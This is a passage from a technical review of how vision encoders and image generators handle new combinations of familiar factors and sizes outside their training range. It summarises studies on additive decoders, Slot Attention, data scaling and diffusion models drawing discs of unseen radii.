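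Two remedies worked. Both made the network represent x and y as patterns in the image before combining them. In the first, each value of x or y had its own grid of numbers, the same size as the image. Penalties during training kept these grids simple enough to build from a few row and column patterns. The grids for x then developed stripes along one axis and the grids for y developed stripes along the other, so later layers could find where the stripes crossed. Without the penalties, the network had the lowest error on familiar positions and the highest on new ones.

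For the second remedy, Liang and colleagues changed only the training data, adding images of single stripes that each showed one value of x or y. A network trained only on stripes drew a cross at new positions, but adding a few images of spots from outside the missing region taught it to draw a spot where the stripes met. The combination also required less data than training on spots alone. For images N pixels wide, the number of training images needed grew with N instead of N³.

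Both remedies worked when the missing region was in a corner, where the circle-drawing model in the 2022 study had failed. It is less clear how they could help with size. A stripe can show a horizontal position without a vertical one, but a picture can't show an object's size without giving it a shape. The training data also included every value of x and y, whereas a model trained on small and medium objects has seen no large ones. The researchers describe the task as a toy and don't claim that their approach will work for all factors.

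Separating the concepts in the input was also not enough in a test with a larger image generator. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) replaced the generator's concept encoder with a frozen one that kept concepts such as "red" and "apple" more separate. Accuracy on unseen combinations improved only marginally, and longer training did not help.

Separate codes may still be necessary. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) argues that perfect performance on new combinations requires a representation that is a sum of separate parts, one for each concept. This is compatible with the failures above, since a network can have separate codes and still combine them wrongly. The paper also describes an earlier study of CLIP, a family of models trained on images and captions, in which the more disentangled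 models were more accurate on new pairs of attributes and objects. However, *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026), in its review of earlier work, calls the link between disentanglement and performance on new combinations unclear.

### Separating the object from its background

Montero, Bowers and Malhotra (2024), in *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation*, tried a different kind of separation with Slot Attention, a model that divides its representation into several slots, which compete for the parts of an image. The decoder draws each slot separately and then combines the results. This encourages the model to keep each object together, but doesn't give size, shape or colour its own coordinate.

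On Shapes3D, Slot Attention could reconstruct pill shapes in colours that never appeared on a pill in training. Its squared pixel error rose from 1.6 in training to 9.8 on these new combinations, but images with an error below 20 usually look the same as the original. A WAE's error rose from 18.7 to 180.3. Disentangled models had failed this test in the 2022 study.

The results were worse for dSprites hearts at angles that had appeared only with other shapes. The model seemed to identify the shape and the angle but drew the heart badly. Yet the average error was only 3.1, and the researchers say that dSprites pictures with errors below 10 usually look right. The average error can evidently stay low even when a small part of a picture is visibly wrong.

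Montero and colleagues explain this by the small details that make up a shape. Only the heart has a dip at the top. If training omits half of the heart's angles, the model has never drawn a dip pointing in those directions, so a new combination of familiar values requires an unfamiliar detail.

To test the explanation, the researchers made a dataset of pentominoes, the twelve shapes formed by joining five equal squares edge to edge. All twelve consist of straight lines and right angles, so when four of the shapes are missing at half of the orientations, the others still provide lines and corners in every direction. FgSeg, a simplified model with a single slot for the object, drew the missing combinations well, with an error of 2.2 compared with 1.1 on familiar ones. The error of a WAE rose from 5.3 to 10.6.

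FgSeg could even draw pentominoes that never appeared in training. Its error on them was 2.6 with three shapes missing. With six missing, the error was 6.4 and the pictures were visibly distorted. Each test used only one seed, so small differences between these numbers mean little.

FgSeg drew the missing combinations well, but its representation did not give each factor a code that remained usable on them. When Montero and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the shape from this representation, its accuracy was 98% on familiar combinations and 50% on the missing ones. The error in predicting the angle was about 19 times higher on the missing combinations. Good reconstructions of large objects would therefore not show that a readout could measure their size.

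None of these tests removed a size from training, but if local features are the main obstacle, models should draw oversized squares and pentominoes better than oversized ellipses and hearts. Enlarging a square or a pentomino lengthens its edges and leaves its corners unchanged. Enlarging an ellipse or a heart flattens its curves, which can produce outlines that were absent from training.

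## When do models cope with new combinations of familiar values?

Models cope with new combinations when they combine factors the same way the renderer does, or when training has covered most combinations of many different values. Unlike extrapolation, composition involves only values that occur in training. The data lack only information about how those values combine, which a correct assumption can supply.

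### An unseen cell and an unseen row

Suppose each image shows two white squares on black, one in the left half and one in the right. The two factors are the side lengths, l and r. The squares never overlap, so the number of white pixels is a sum:

N(l, r) = a(l) + b(r).

The true rule is a(l) = l² and b(r) = r², but the model knows only that N is a sum of two unknown functions. It trains on three cells of this grid:

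| | Right side 5 | Right side 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Left side 4 | 41 | 80 |
| Left side 6 | 61 | not in training |
| Left side 10 | not in training | not in training |

The missing cell in the second row follows from the three known ones:

N(6, 8) = N(6, 5) + N(4, 8) − N(4, 5) = 61 + 80 − 41 = 100.

The correct count is 36 + 64 = 100. The model did not need the rule that area is the square of the side. The same sum works for each pixel separately, so it gives the whole image as well as the count.

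Every cell in the bottom row contains a(10), which appears in no training image. The same formula gives N(10, 8) = N(10, 5) + 39, but N(10, 5) is missing too. The model can work out that enlarging the right square adds 39 pixels, but not how many pixels the left square has. If it continued a(4) = 16 and a(6) = 36 in a straight line, it would get a(10) = 76 instead of 100, and the sum rule allows this answer. A single training image from the row would be enough to correct it. For example, if the model learned that N(10, 5) is 125, it could add 39 to get N(10, 8) = 164.

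### Networks that fail on one missing pair

Ordinary networks can fail even when training lacks only one combination of values. In *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023) removed every image with one pairing of shape and size, such as the smallest squares. They trained an encoder on the remaining images, then trained a readout to classify shape and size from the encoder's output. The table gives accuracy on a random test set and on the missing pairing, averaged over five to eight choices of pairing and adjusted so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. MTD is a method that learns from the true factor values.

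| Images | Factor | β-VAE, random | β-VAE, new pair | MTD, random | MTD, new pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | shape | 82.4 | 0.0 | 99.7 | 0.0 |
| dSprites | size | 66.2 | 61.6 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Shapes3D | shape | 96.3 | 33.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Shapes3D | size | 96.9 | 67.7 | 100.0 | 0.5 |
| MPI3D | shape | 90.5 | 89.0 | 99.8 | 23.3 |
| MPI3D | size | 77.4 | 3.7 | 95.0 | 0.0 |

With the β-VAE on dSprites, the readout identified the shape of the new pair no better than chance, but identified its size almost as well as on a random test set. On MPI3D, it identified the shape well but the size poorly, probably because MPI3D has only two sizes. If large cubes are missing from training, every training cube is small, so the readout can learn that all cubes are small without making any training errors.

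The readout might therefore be at fault instead of the encoder. Mahon and colleagues tested this with a linear readout, which they considered too simple to learn such a link, and most scores were even lower. This doesn't fully rule out the readout as the cause, since a linear readout can still make "square" less likely as objects get smaller.

### Building the sum into the decoder

One remedy is to allow the model to combine factors only by adding, as in the example with two squares. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, studied decoders of the form

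f(z) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + …

Each zᵢ is a group of coordinates, such as the position of one ball. Each fᵢ turns its group into an image, and the decoder adds the images pixel by pixel. Training uses no labels, so the model must also discover which coordinates belong together. Lachapelle and colleagues proved that such a decoder finds the right groups and draws every combination of their familiar values correctly, under these conditions:

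- The true renderer is also a sum of this kind, and the model reproduces the training images exactly.
- The image changes in a sufficiently curved way as the factors change. If it changed along straight lines, a decoder that mixed the factors could fit equally well.
- The factors vary continuously, and the training combinations form one connected region.
- Within each part of the sum, different values produce different images.

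They call the result "Cartesian-product extrapolation", but it never goes beyond the values seen in training, so here it counts as composition.

The example of the two squares also shows why the region must be connected. Suppose left sides of 4 and 6 occur only with right sides of 5 and 8, while left sides of 10 and 12 occur only with right sides of 11 and 13. A model could add 7 to the correct values of a(10) and a(12) and subtract 7 from those of b(11) and b(13) without changing its predicted count for any training image. Its prediction for left side 10 and right side 5 would then be wrong by 7, although both values are familiar.

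In one experiment, two balls moved up and down, and no training image had both in the upper half. The additive decoder could produce images with both balls in the upper half, but an ordinary decoder could not. The additive model's codes also tracked the true heights in this missing region better, with an average score of 89.5 out of 100 over ten random starts, compared with 73.7 for the ordinary model. A few bad starts pulled the additive average down. The additive model did worse when one ball never appeared at middle heights during training, which split the training region in two.

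Lachapelle and colleagues stress that disentanglement alone doesn't guarantee correct new combinations. The decoder must also be restricted, because an unrestricted one can mix separate codes, as the networks of Liang and colleagues did.

### Objects that hide each other

A sum cannot represent one object hiding another. When a ball moves in front of a second ball, the second ball's code stays the same but some of its pixels disappear. If the two squares overlapped by 12 pixels in the unseen image, the true count would be 88, but the sum would still give 100.

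Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, allow for this with a more general form:

f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K)).

Each φ draws one component, such as a sprite (a small flat shape), on its own canvas. The composition function C then combines the canvases and can place one sprite in front of another. The researchers supply C in advance, and the model learns the φ functions from images with known factor values.

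Wiedemer and colleagues' theorem guarantees that a model handles new combinations correctly if it fits the training distribution perfectly and two main conditions hold, along with some technical ones. First, every component value in the test must also occur in training. The theorem does not cover missing values, which they treat as a problem of interpolation or extrapolation. Second, the training images must reveal each component completely. A sprite can be partly hidden in any one image, but each of its pixels must be visible in at least one image. Mathematically, the derivatives of C with respect to the component, summed over images that contain it, must form a matrix of full rank.

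One test of this used pairs of sprites that varied in position, shape, size and colour. In training, one sprite varied freely while the other stayed at or near a base setting. A single ordinary network had an R² of 0.948 on familiar combinations but −0.500 over all combinations. A model with the composition function built in had an R² of 0.957 on familiar combinations and 0.951 over all combinations.

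As expected, models did worse when the training data broke the conditions. When training always hid part of the background sprite, R² over all combinations fell to 0.589, with large differences between runs. When some positions of one sprite were missing, R² fell only to 0.895, but the errors were concentrated at exactly those positions. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since no training set could meet the visibility condition in a version with transparent pixels, yet the model still reached an R² of 0.979.

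It can also be hard to tell whether a real dataset meets the conditions. *Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data* (2025) relates its method to this theory but offers no guarantee, because the rank condition is difficult to verify.

### Why a large heart is harder than two sprites

The components in this theorem are whole sprites. In training, each sprite takes every shape at every size, including a large heart, and the test only pairs sprites in new combinations. If no sprite were ever a large heart in training, a component value would be missing and the guarantee would no longer apply.

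Treating shape and size as separate components of a sum does not work either. Consider a pixel near the corner of a large square, where 1 means white:

| | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 0 | 1 |
| Heart | 0 | 0 |

The sum gives 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 for the large heart, which would put a square's corner on the heart. The additive theorem also requires continuous factors, so it does not cover shape. Floor and wall colour in Shapes3D are closer to the additive case, which is consistent with tests by Montero and colleagues in which some models succeeded on new pairs of these colours.

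A quantity calculated from an image can be the sum of a shape term and a size term, even though the pixels themselves are not. The logarithm of a shape's area is an example. If a shape grows without changing its proportions, its area is a constant for that shape times the square of its size, and taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. So if a small square covers 100 pixels, a large square 400 and a small heart 60, the large heart must cover 60 × 400 / 100 = 240. A network could therefore handle new pairs of shape and size if its representation were additive.

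*Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (2025) concludes that the constraints needed to give a decoder the right structure are simple and easy to enforce, while those for an encoder are much more complex and generally infeasible to impose through the architecture or training penalties. The paper suggests learning a decoder and then inverting it by searching for the factor values that would produce a given image. The supervised networks in the benchmark of Schott and colleagues learned to predict the factors directly, so the guarantees for decoders don't apply to them.

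### More images or more combinations?

Without built-in structure, a network has to learn from the training data how factors combine. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, tested whether more data help. They used two factors with n values each, trained models on k combinations per value, and tested them on the rest of the n × n grid.

In one test with n = 3 and k = 1, each value of one factor occurred with only one value of the other. For example, every red object might be a square, every blue one a heart and every green one an ellipse. A network can then predict the shape from the colour alone, and more images of red squares do not show whether "square" refers to the colour or the shape. Quadrupling the number of images did not help much, and accuracy on unseen combinations remained 60 to 80 percentage points lower than on familiar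 ones.

Adding combinations helped much more. For a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, Uselis and colleagues describe three phases:

- With less than about 10% of the combinations in training, accuracy on unseen ones was no better than chance.
- At moderate coverage, a readout trained on all combinations could identify both factors from the network's features. The network's own accuracy on unseen combinations was still only about 60% to 80%.
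- Above about 75% coverage, the features became close to a sum of one vector per factor value, with an R² above 0.8. Accuracy on unseen combinations passed 90% on most of the datasets.

These results are optimistic because the researchers used the test combinations to choose the best version of each network.

Uselis and colleagues also proved that a linear classifier can get every unseen combination right after training on only two combinations per value, provided the features are exactly additive and the vectors for the values are as independent as a sum allows. With ten values per factor, that is 20 of the 100 combinations. In practice, the features became strongly additive only in networks that had already trained on most of the combinations.

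Success depends on more than the share of combinations seen in training. Removing one pair of shape and size from dSprites leaves 17 of 18 pairs in training, or 94%, yet Mahon and colleagues found chance-level accuracy on shape. The number of values may explain much of the difference. When Uselis and colleagues increased the number of values but always left out one combination per value, accuracy on unseen combinations rose even though the total number of images stayed the same. With only three shapes, a network can memorise a separate rule for each pair more easily than with ten or twenty.

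Pretraining helps models cope with new combinations of familiar values. Uselis and colleagues took frozen features from models such as CLIP and DINOv2 and estimated one vector per factor value from two combinations per value. On every dataset, the best model identified at least one factor with over 90% accuracy on unseen combinations. CLIP did best on colour, and DINOv2 did best on shape, size and orientation. No model was perfect, and readouts trained on any of these features improved with more training combinations.

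### What a representation needs

The same three researchers later asked whether models can handle new combinations without additive features. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, they consider a frozen encoder with a linear readout. The readout must classify every combination correctly and assign it the same probabilities, whichever permitted set of combinations it was trained on. They call the second requirement stability.

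For factors with two values and classifiers trained in the usual way, a model can provably succeed on every combination only if its features are a sum of one vector per factor and changes in different factors move the features in perpendicular directions. The directions must be perpendicular because changing an object's colour must not alter the readout's confidence about its shape, so the features have to move parallel to the boundary between shapes. In this setting, additive, perpendicular features are also enough for success on every combination.

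The theorem's stability condition is stricter than it first appears. A readout could classify every combination correctly but become slightly more or less confident after training on a different set, and the theorem doesn't rule out other kinds of features in that case. The researchers call stability an idealisation.

Real models only partly meet the conditions. Across CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models, a sum of one vector per factor value explained about 40% to 60% of the variation in the relevant features, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. The average similarity between the directions of different factors was 0.09 to 0.12, where 0 means perpendicular, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. When readouts were trained on 10% of all combinations, models with more additive features were more accurate on unseen combinations. This is a correlation between models, so it does not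 show that making a model's features more additive would make it more accurate.

In one DINO model, the features of dSprites objects moved in a nearly constant direction as size increased. A readout could in principle extrapolate in this direction to larger objects, but the theorem covers only values that occur in training, so it does not determine where a larger object's features would lie.

### What an image generator learns to predict

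In image generators, success on new combinations also depends on the training objective. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, first released in October 2025, compares two common designs. MaskGIT turns an image into a grid of codes from a fixed list, hides some, and learns to fill them in. DiT learns to remove noise from continuous numbers that describe the image.

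Most of the experiments used Shapes2D, in which an object is a circle or triangle, red or blue, and large or small. The training set had four of the eight combinations: a large red circle and three versions of it that each changed one factor. Of the four missing combinations, three differ from the nearest training combination in one factor, and the small blue triangle differs in two. If the effects of the factors added up, the training combinations would determine all the others.

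DiT learned to draw the new combinations, while MaskGIT mostly failed on the small blue triangle. The researchers then changed one part of the design at a time. Predicting continuous numbers instead of choosing from a list helped most. The method of turning images into codes and the hiding of parts of the image both made little difference to the final result. Changing MaskGIT's learning rate, network depth, batch size or training length did not fix its failures.

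Another comparison used two generators that produce an image piece by piece in a fixed order, where one predicts codes and the other continuous numbers. The table shows how often a classifier found all the requested factors in the image.

| Objective | Familiar combinations | One factor away | Two factors away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing from a list | 86.7% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| Continuous numbers | 90.2% | 64.1% | 46.9% |

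If each factor's value were random, 12.5% of the pictures would match the request. The first generator did worse than this on the small blue triangle, which suggests it tended to produce combinations from its training data. The second did much better but still failed more than half the time.

The cause is uncertain, but the researchers suspect that errors in continuous numbers give the network smoother feedback, which makes it easier to keep factors separate. When they added a second, continuous objective to MaskGIT's training, the model handled new combinations better and fewer of its internal parts responded to several factors at once, which supports this explanation.

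The paper also tests models on Shapes3D, where it groups sizes 0 to 5 as low and 6 and 7 as high. It splits the ten colours into seven and three, and separates cubes and cylinders from spheres. If training follows the same pattern as on Shapes2D, it covers 190 of the 240 combinations of colour, shape and size, including large cubes and cylinders in the first seven colours but no large spheres. A large pink sphere differs from the nearest training images in two factors, but its size is familiar, so drawing it correctly is composition rather than extrapolation.

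Even DiT needed complete descriptions of its training images to handle new combinations reliably. In the main experiments, it received exact values for colour and size. When the researchers replaced these with simple labels such as "large", its results became less reliable. When they left out each factor with a probability of 10%, DiT typically failed on some new combinations. With incomplete descriptions, a request for a large blue triangle could produce a large red one, which was in the training set. Text prompts caused similar problems, since a caption such as "a small circle" gives neither the exact size nor the colour.

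## Can image generators draw sizes they were never shown?

Image generators can draw objects slightly larger or smaller than those in their training images, but their drawings soon become inaccurate as sizes move further outside the training range. In Sethi and colleagues' main experiment, generators trained on discs with radii from 5 to 20 pixels drew accurate discs up to a radius of about 24 and failed at every radius from 27 to 30.

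A network that predicts the size of a large disc has to measure the disc and then output a number, and either step can cause a wrong answer. A generator receives the radius as a number, so it only has to draw a disc of that size. The drawing also shows how the model went wrong, not just by how much. However, the number 25 is new to a generator trained on radii from 5 to 20, so it is still unclear whether an error comes from how the network encodes the number or how it draws the disc.

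### Discs from 5 to 20 pixels

These tests use the Visual Generative Lab, a framework that trains diffusion models from scratch on simple drawings. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To make a new image, it starts with pure noise and removes some of it at each of 250 steps. The standard model is a small diffusion transformer (DiT) with 22 million parameters. It divides a 64 × 64 image into 1,024 patches, called tokens, and processes them together with an extra token that encodes the requested radius.

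Sethi and colleagues trained this model on 10,000 images, 625 for each whole-number radius, and repeated the training with three seeds. They generated 20 discs for each radius they tested. A disc passes if its overlap with the correct disc is at least 90% of the area the two cover together. This allows an error of about 5% in the radius, so when the requested radius is 25, a disc with a radius from 23.7 to 26.4 can pass.

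| Requested radius | Generator | Always drawing the nearest trained size |
|---|---|---|
| Trained (5, 6, … 20) | 100% | 100% |
| Halfway between trained values | 96.8% | about 70% |
| Outside the range (1–4 and 21–30) | 51.5% | 7.1% |

The last column shows how well a model could score without any rule for size, by always drawing the nearest size it was trained on. Outside the training range, this passes only at radius 21, where a disc of radius 20 is close enough. The generators did much better, so they had learned more than a set of sixteen discs.

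The 51.5% averages near-perfect results close to the training range and complete failure further away. Every disc passed at radii 3, 4, 21 and 22. At least half of a run's discs passed in all three runs at radius 24, in two runs at 25 and in one at 26. No disc passed from 27 to 30, so the average would have been higher if the test had stopped at 25. Below the training range, 45% of discs passed at radius 2, and the models drew nothing at radius 1.

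The held-out sizes in dSprites are 12.5% and 25% larger than the largest training size, which corresponds to radii of 22.5 and 25 here. These generators mostly succeed at those radii, so a test with as narrow a range as the one in dSprites could miss a failure that begins just beyond it. The two tests use different scores and different networks, so comparing them doesn't show that drawing a new size is easier than predicting one.

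The large discs that failed looked increasingly square, but their average size kept growing beyond the training range instead of stopping at the largest trained size or falling back to the mean. At every out-of-range radius except 1, the drawings' average overlap with the correct disc was better than that of the nearest trained size. At a requested radius of 30, a disc of radius 20 would have an overlap of 0.44, and the average can exceed this only if the drawings cover more area, on average, than that disc.

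A disc of radius 30 almost fills the canvas, so lack of space might seem to explain the failure. Single runs with other training ranges argue against this:

| Trained radii | Smallest successful radius | Largest successful radius |
|---|---|---|
| 9–16 | 5 | 18 |
| 5–20 | 3 | 24 |
| 11–26 | 7 | at least 32 |

The model trained on discs up to size 16 failed at size 20, which the standard model draws perfectly. The model trained on discs up to size 26 succeeded at size 32, where the disc touches all four edges of the canvas. The limit moves with the training range, so large discs are not inherently hard to draw.

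### More images, larger models and other codes

Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images did not change the limit. On a shorter test that stopped at radius 25, accuracy outside the range was 77.6% with 10,000 images, 76.3% with 20,000, 75.4% with 40,000 and 80.4% with 80,000. These differences are within the variation between seeds. The number of training steps stayed almost the same, and every set used the same sixteen radii, so the larger sets added images but no new sizes.

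A model with about 306 million parameters, roughly fourteen times as many, scored 44.5% on out-of-range sizes. It also did worse on radii between the trained ones, at 85.3%. Other design choices changed accuracy a lot, mostly lowering it. The table gives accuracy on out-of-range sizes and, for comparison, on out-of-range arrow directions.

| Model | Size | Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 51.5% | 68.0% |
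| Sinusoidal code for the requested value | 7.1% | 26.6% |
| Rotary code for the requested value | 9.9% | 38.1% |
| Requested value in a sentence, encoded by CLIP | 0.0% | 8.4% |
| Requested value adjusts every layer (AdaLN) | 31.0% | 58.5% |
| Compressed images, 16 tokens | 7.1% | 21.2% |
| U-Net instead of a transformer | 21.2% | 11.2% |
| Larger transformer | 44.5% | 62.0% |
| Always drawing the nearest trained value | 7.1% | 11.2% |

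The way the model encodes the requested radius had one of the strongest effects. The standard model multiplies the radius by a list of learned weights and passes the result through a small network. A sinusoidal code turns the radius into sines and cosines of many frequencies, and a rotary code uses the radius to rotate pairs of numbers in a learned vector. Transformers commonly use both of these codes to represent a token's position in a sequence. When Sethi and colleagues plotted the codes for increasing radii, the standard codes followed a smooth path that almost never turned back, while the sinusoidal codes followed a winding one. The researchers suggest that it is easier to extrapolate from a code that preserves the order of the sizes.

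The rotary model scored 95.3% on radii between the trained ones, almost as high as the standard model, so tests inside the training range did not reveal its weakness. Across all the designs, accuracy between trained values was only weakly related to accuracy outside the training range, for both size and position. The choice of inputs had a similar effect in the sine experiment by Aguilar and colleagues.

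The effect of compression is less clear. Many image generators work on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, instead of its pixels. In the standard comparison, compression reduced accuracy on new sizes to 7.1%, but it also left the model with only 16 tokens. A compressed model with 64 tokens reached 36.1% in a single run. On 128 × 128-pixel images, a compressed model with 64 tokens scored 47.5%, compared with 46.8% for models that worked on pixels. Much of the loss on size therefore seems to come from having too few tokens. On rotation, the compressed models still performed poorly with more tokens.

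Guidance, a common setting that makes an image follow the request more closely, did not remove the limit either. In a model trained to use it, moderate guidance raised the largest successful radius from 22 to 24. Very strong guidance reduced accuracy on out-of-range sizes to below 10%.

### Why some runs mastered new angles

Rotation is the only factor for which some runs passed on the entire out-of-range set. Sethi and colleagues trained ten models on arrows at every whole degree from 45 to 315, then had them draw the missing angles around 0. Four models had an average error below 2 degrees, three had errors of 8 to 15 degrees, and three had errors of 43 to 59 degrees. Near 0, the last three drew X-shaped blobs instead of arrows.

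The ten models had the same design and training data, and differed only in their seeds. Their average errors on angles halfway between trained ones were all between 0.52 and 0.57 degrees, and those errors alone would not have shown which models succeeded and which failed.

The way the angle was coded helped the successful runs. Its code consists of its sine and cosine, which locate a point on a circle. The code for 0 degrees is (0, 1). Its cosine of 1 exceeds the largest in training, about 0.71, but the point has trained points on both sides of it on the circle, while a radius of 30 has trained values on only one side.

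A periodic code does not guarantee that a model can draw angles missing from its training data. Six of the ten models failed on some of the missing angles, and the U-Net, which used the same sines and cosines, did no better than drawing the nearest trained angle. The spacing of the training angles also mattered. A model trained on angles 30 degrees apart, from 45 to 285 degrees, passed the test on only 14.7% of the out-of-range requests, although it drew its training angles almost perfectly.

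Models extrapolated sizes better than angles at the same relative distance from the training range, although rotation has the higher overall average. The missing angles are at most 45 degrees outside a training range that is 270 degrees wide, or one sixth of its width. Within that relative distance, every disc had the right size, while rotation averaged 68.0%. Size has the lower overall average because its test extends farther, up to two thirds of the width of its training range.

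Counting results also varied widely between runs. After training on images with two to seven discs, the models averaged 52.5% on requests for zero, one, eight or nine. One of the three runs failed on every new number except zero.

### When only one factor is out of range

The same study tested new combinations of familiar values and found that the number of different combinations in training mattered more than the number of images. In one set of runs, each with about 15,000 images, the generator had to draw four shapes in eight colours. Accuracy on missing combinations was 38% after training on 8 of the 32 combinations, 90% after 16, and 100% after 24. In another comparison, tripling the number of images of the same combinations gave no consistent improvement. This agrees with what Uselis and colleagues found for networks that recognise factors.

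Size and shape were harder to combine. Trained on 75% of their combinations, the generator drew the right shape in 93.7% of the cases left out of training but the right size in only 72.3%. Most of the size errors were triangles drawn about 8% too large. Sethi and colleagues point out that the same size number corresponds to a different area for each shape, so the model can't learn one meaning for the number and apply it to every shape.

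Training an image generator on more combinations of position and size does not make it reliable at drawing sizes it was never shown. A model trained on 75% of the combinations, with disc radii from 6 to 14, drew the missing combinations almost perfectly. When asked for a radius of 16 or 18, it drew only 21.8% of the discs at the right size.

An unseen size did not damage the rest of the picture, but an unseen position did. The table shows how often a model that controlled four factors got each one right. Its training data covered radii from 6 to 14 and positions from the left side of the canvas to slightly right of the centre.

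| Request | Size | Position | Shape | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New combination of familiar values | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| New size | 54.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| New position | 79.5% | 0% | 32.0% | 100% |
| New size and new position | 50.5% | 0% | 19.2% | 100% |

When only the size was new, the errors were limited to size, much like those of the image encoders that Schott and colleagues call modular. But when only the position was new, nearly two thirds of the drawings contained a malformed object that matched none of the shapes.

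These results are for one model, and the drop in size accuracy varied. In two runs of a model without colour, a new position reduced size accuracy to 30.9% and 84.7%. In the model that controlled only position and size, it fell to 8.9%. The effect went in the same direction each time, and no model got the position wrong because of a new size.

Position was also the harder factor when it was the only one a model controlled. Sethi and colleagues trained generators on discs centred up to 18 pixels from the middle of the canvas, horizontally and vertically. When the requested position was 4.6 pixels outside that square, 49% of discs were within 2 pixels of the right place, but only 11% were at 5.8 pixels outside. Some drawings contained several discs, and at the most distant positions the disc was usually too close to the centre.

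The failures to draw objects further to the right can't all be explained by the need to light pixels that were always background in training. In the model for position and size, a disc of radius 6 at the held-out position extends 20 pixels to the right of the centre, while discs of radius 14 at the nearest trained position extend 21. Yet only 3.7% of all drawings at the held-out position were in the right place. Even if all of those were discs of radius 6, which made up a fifth of the requests, more than four fifths of the discs of that size were misplaced.

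### Models that receive the size in words

Sethi and colleagues also tested eight pretrained text-to-image models, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to FLUX.2 klein, which came out in 2026. The prompts asked for a red circle on a white background with a diameter between 10% and 90% of the image width. A circle passed if its diameter was within 25% of the requested diameter.

None of the models followed the requested size. Their accuracy ranged from 11.4% to 31.7%, and none did better than chance, estimated by randomly reassigning the requests among the finished images. Increasing the requested diameter from 10% to 90% of the image width made the circles wider by only about 1 to 6 percentage points on average. FLUX.2 klein put the circle in the right one of nine grid cells 89.4% of the time and pointed an arrow in the right one of eight directions 74.4% of the time, but its score for size was 16.7%.

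This failure differs from the one with discs of radius 27. The training images of these models probably contain circles of many sizes, so the requested sizes need not be new. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (2025) separates the two problems by distinguishing the images a model can produce from those a user can get it to produce. In its user study of text-to-image models, people consistently had difficulty getting the image they wanted.

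The CLIP row in the table of designs suggests one reason why words are a poor way to request a size. That model received the radius in a sentence encoded by a frozen CLIP text encoder. It drew the trained radii perfectly but scored only 13.3% on radii halfway between them, compared with 96.8% for the standard model. Its score of zero outside the trained range is unsurprising, since it rarely succeeded even between neighbouring radii such as 10 and 11. The experiment used one seed and one text encoder, and the eight pretrained models did not include the largest commercial generators.

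### Earlier tests on photographs

Researchers had noticed limits on size before anyone trained generators on controlled discs. Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, studied BigGAN, which generates photographs of a requested ImageNet class. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator G together with a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. The generator turns a list of random numbers, z, into an image. BigGAN has no input for size, so the researchers looked for a direction w in which moving z would enlarge the object:

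G(z + αw) ≈ zoom(G(z), α).

Here α sets the amount of zoom. Small steps worked, but larger ones had less and less effect. A generated Persian cat stopped growing at some point, however far the researchers moved z. Zooming out too far made the pictures unrealistic.

The generator tended to be able to change an object's size more when the training photographs showed that object at a wider range of sizes. ImageNet shows laptops at many sizes and robins at a narrow range of sizes, and the generator could change the size of laptops much more. Across 100 classes, the correlation between the spread of sizes in the photographs and the change the generator could make was 0.37, or 0.60 with a more flexible path through z. A straight-line fit would therefore explain about 14% or 36% of the differences between classes, so the range of sizes in training mattered but left most of those differences unexplained.

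Jahanian and colleagues also found that StyleGAN, a GAN trained on faces, could produce green faces, although its training photographs contained none. It preserved the shapes of objects less well when the researchers zoomed or shifted the image. When they trained a simpler GAN on handwritten digits and added zoomed copies to its training set, the digits kept their shape over a wider range of zoom.

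A generator can also produce a narrower range of positions and sizes than its training set contains. *Transforming and Projecting Images into Class-conditional Generative Networks* (2020) used an object detector to compare 10,000 real photographs with 10,000 images from BigGAN. Most objects in the photographs are near the centre. BigGAN placed objects there even more often and largely omitted the rare positions. Object height and width showed similar trends, so a size that is rare in the training set may be almost absent from the output.

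Part of the difficulty with position comes from the design of the network. Convolutional layers usually surround the image with a border of zeros, and *Positional Encoding as Spatial Inductive Bias in GANs* (2020) showed that this border acts as a hidden code for position. In *Toward Spatially Unbiased Generative Models*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained StyleGAN2 on digits that appeared only in the upper left corner. When they shifted the network's input to move a digit elsewhere, the digit changed shape. They then gave the network an explicit sinusoidal code for every location at each resolution, and the digits kept their shape in new places.

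Sinusoidal codes helped in Choi and colleagues' work but hurt in the Visual Generative Lab because the tasks were different. Choi and colleagues wrapped the shifted codes around the edges of the image, so the network received familiar codes in new places. In the Visual Generative Lab, a requested radius of 30 produces a code that the network has never received. Choi and colleagues' method could also generate faces at 384 and 512 pixels after training at 256. This is a different problem from drawing a larger object on the same canvas, because the faces still filled the usual share of the picture.

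### Balls of unseen size and speed

A related question is whether a video generator trained on simple motion learns the rule behind it. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models on computer-made videos of moving balls. This Kang is not the one who studied networks that fall back on a constant. The training balls had radii from 0.7 to 1.5 and speeds from 1 to 4, in simulator units. The tests included radii from 0.3 to 0.6 and from 1.5 to 2.0, and speeds below 0.8 and above 4.5.

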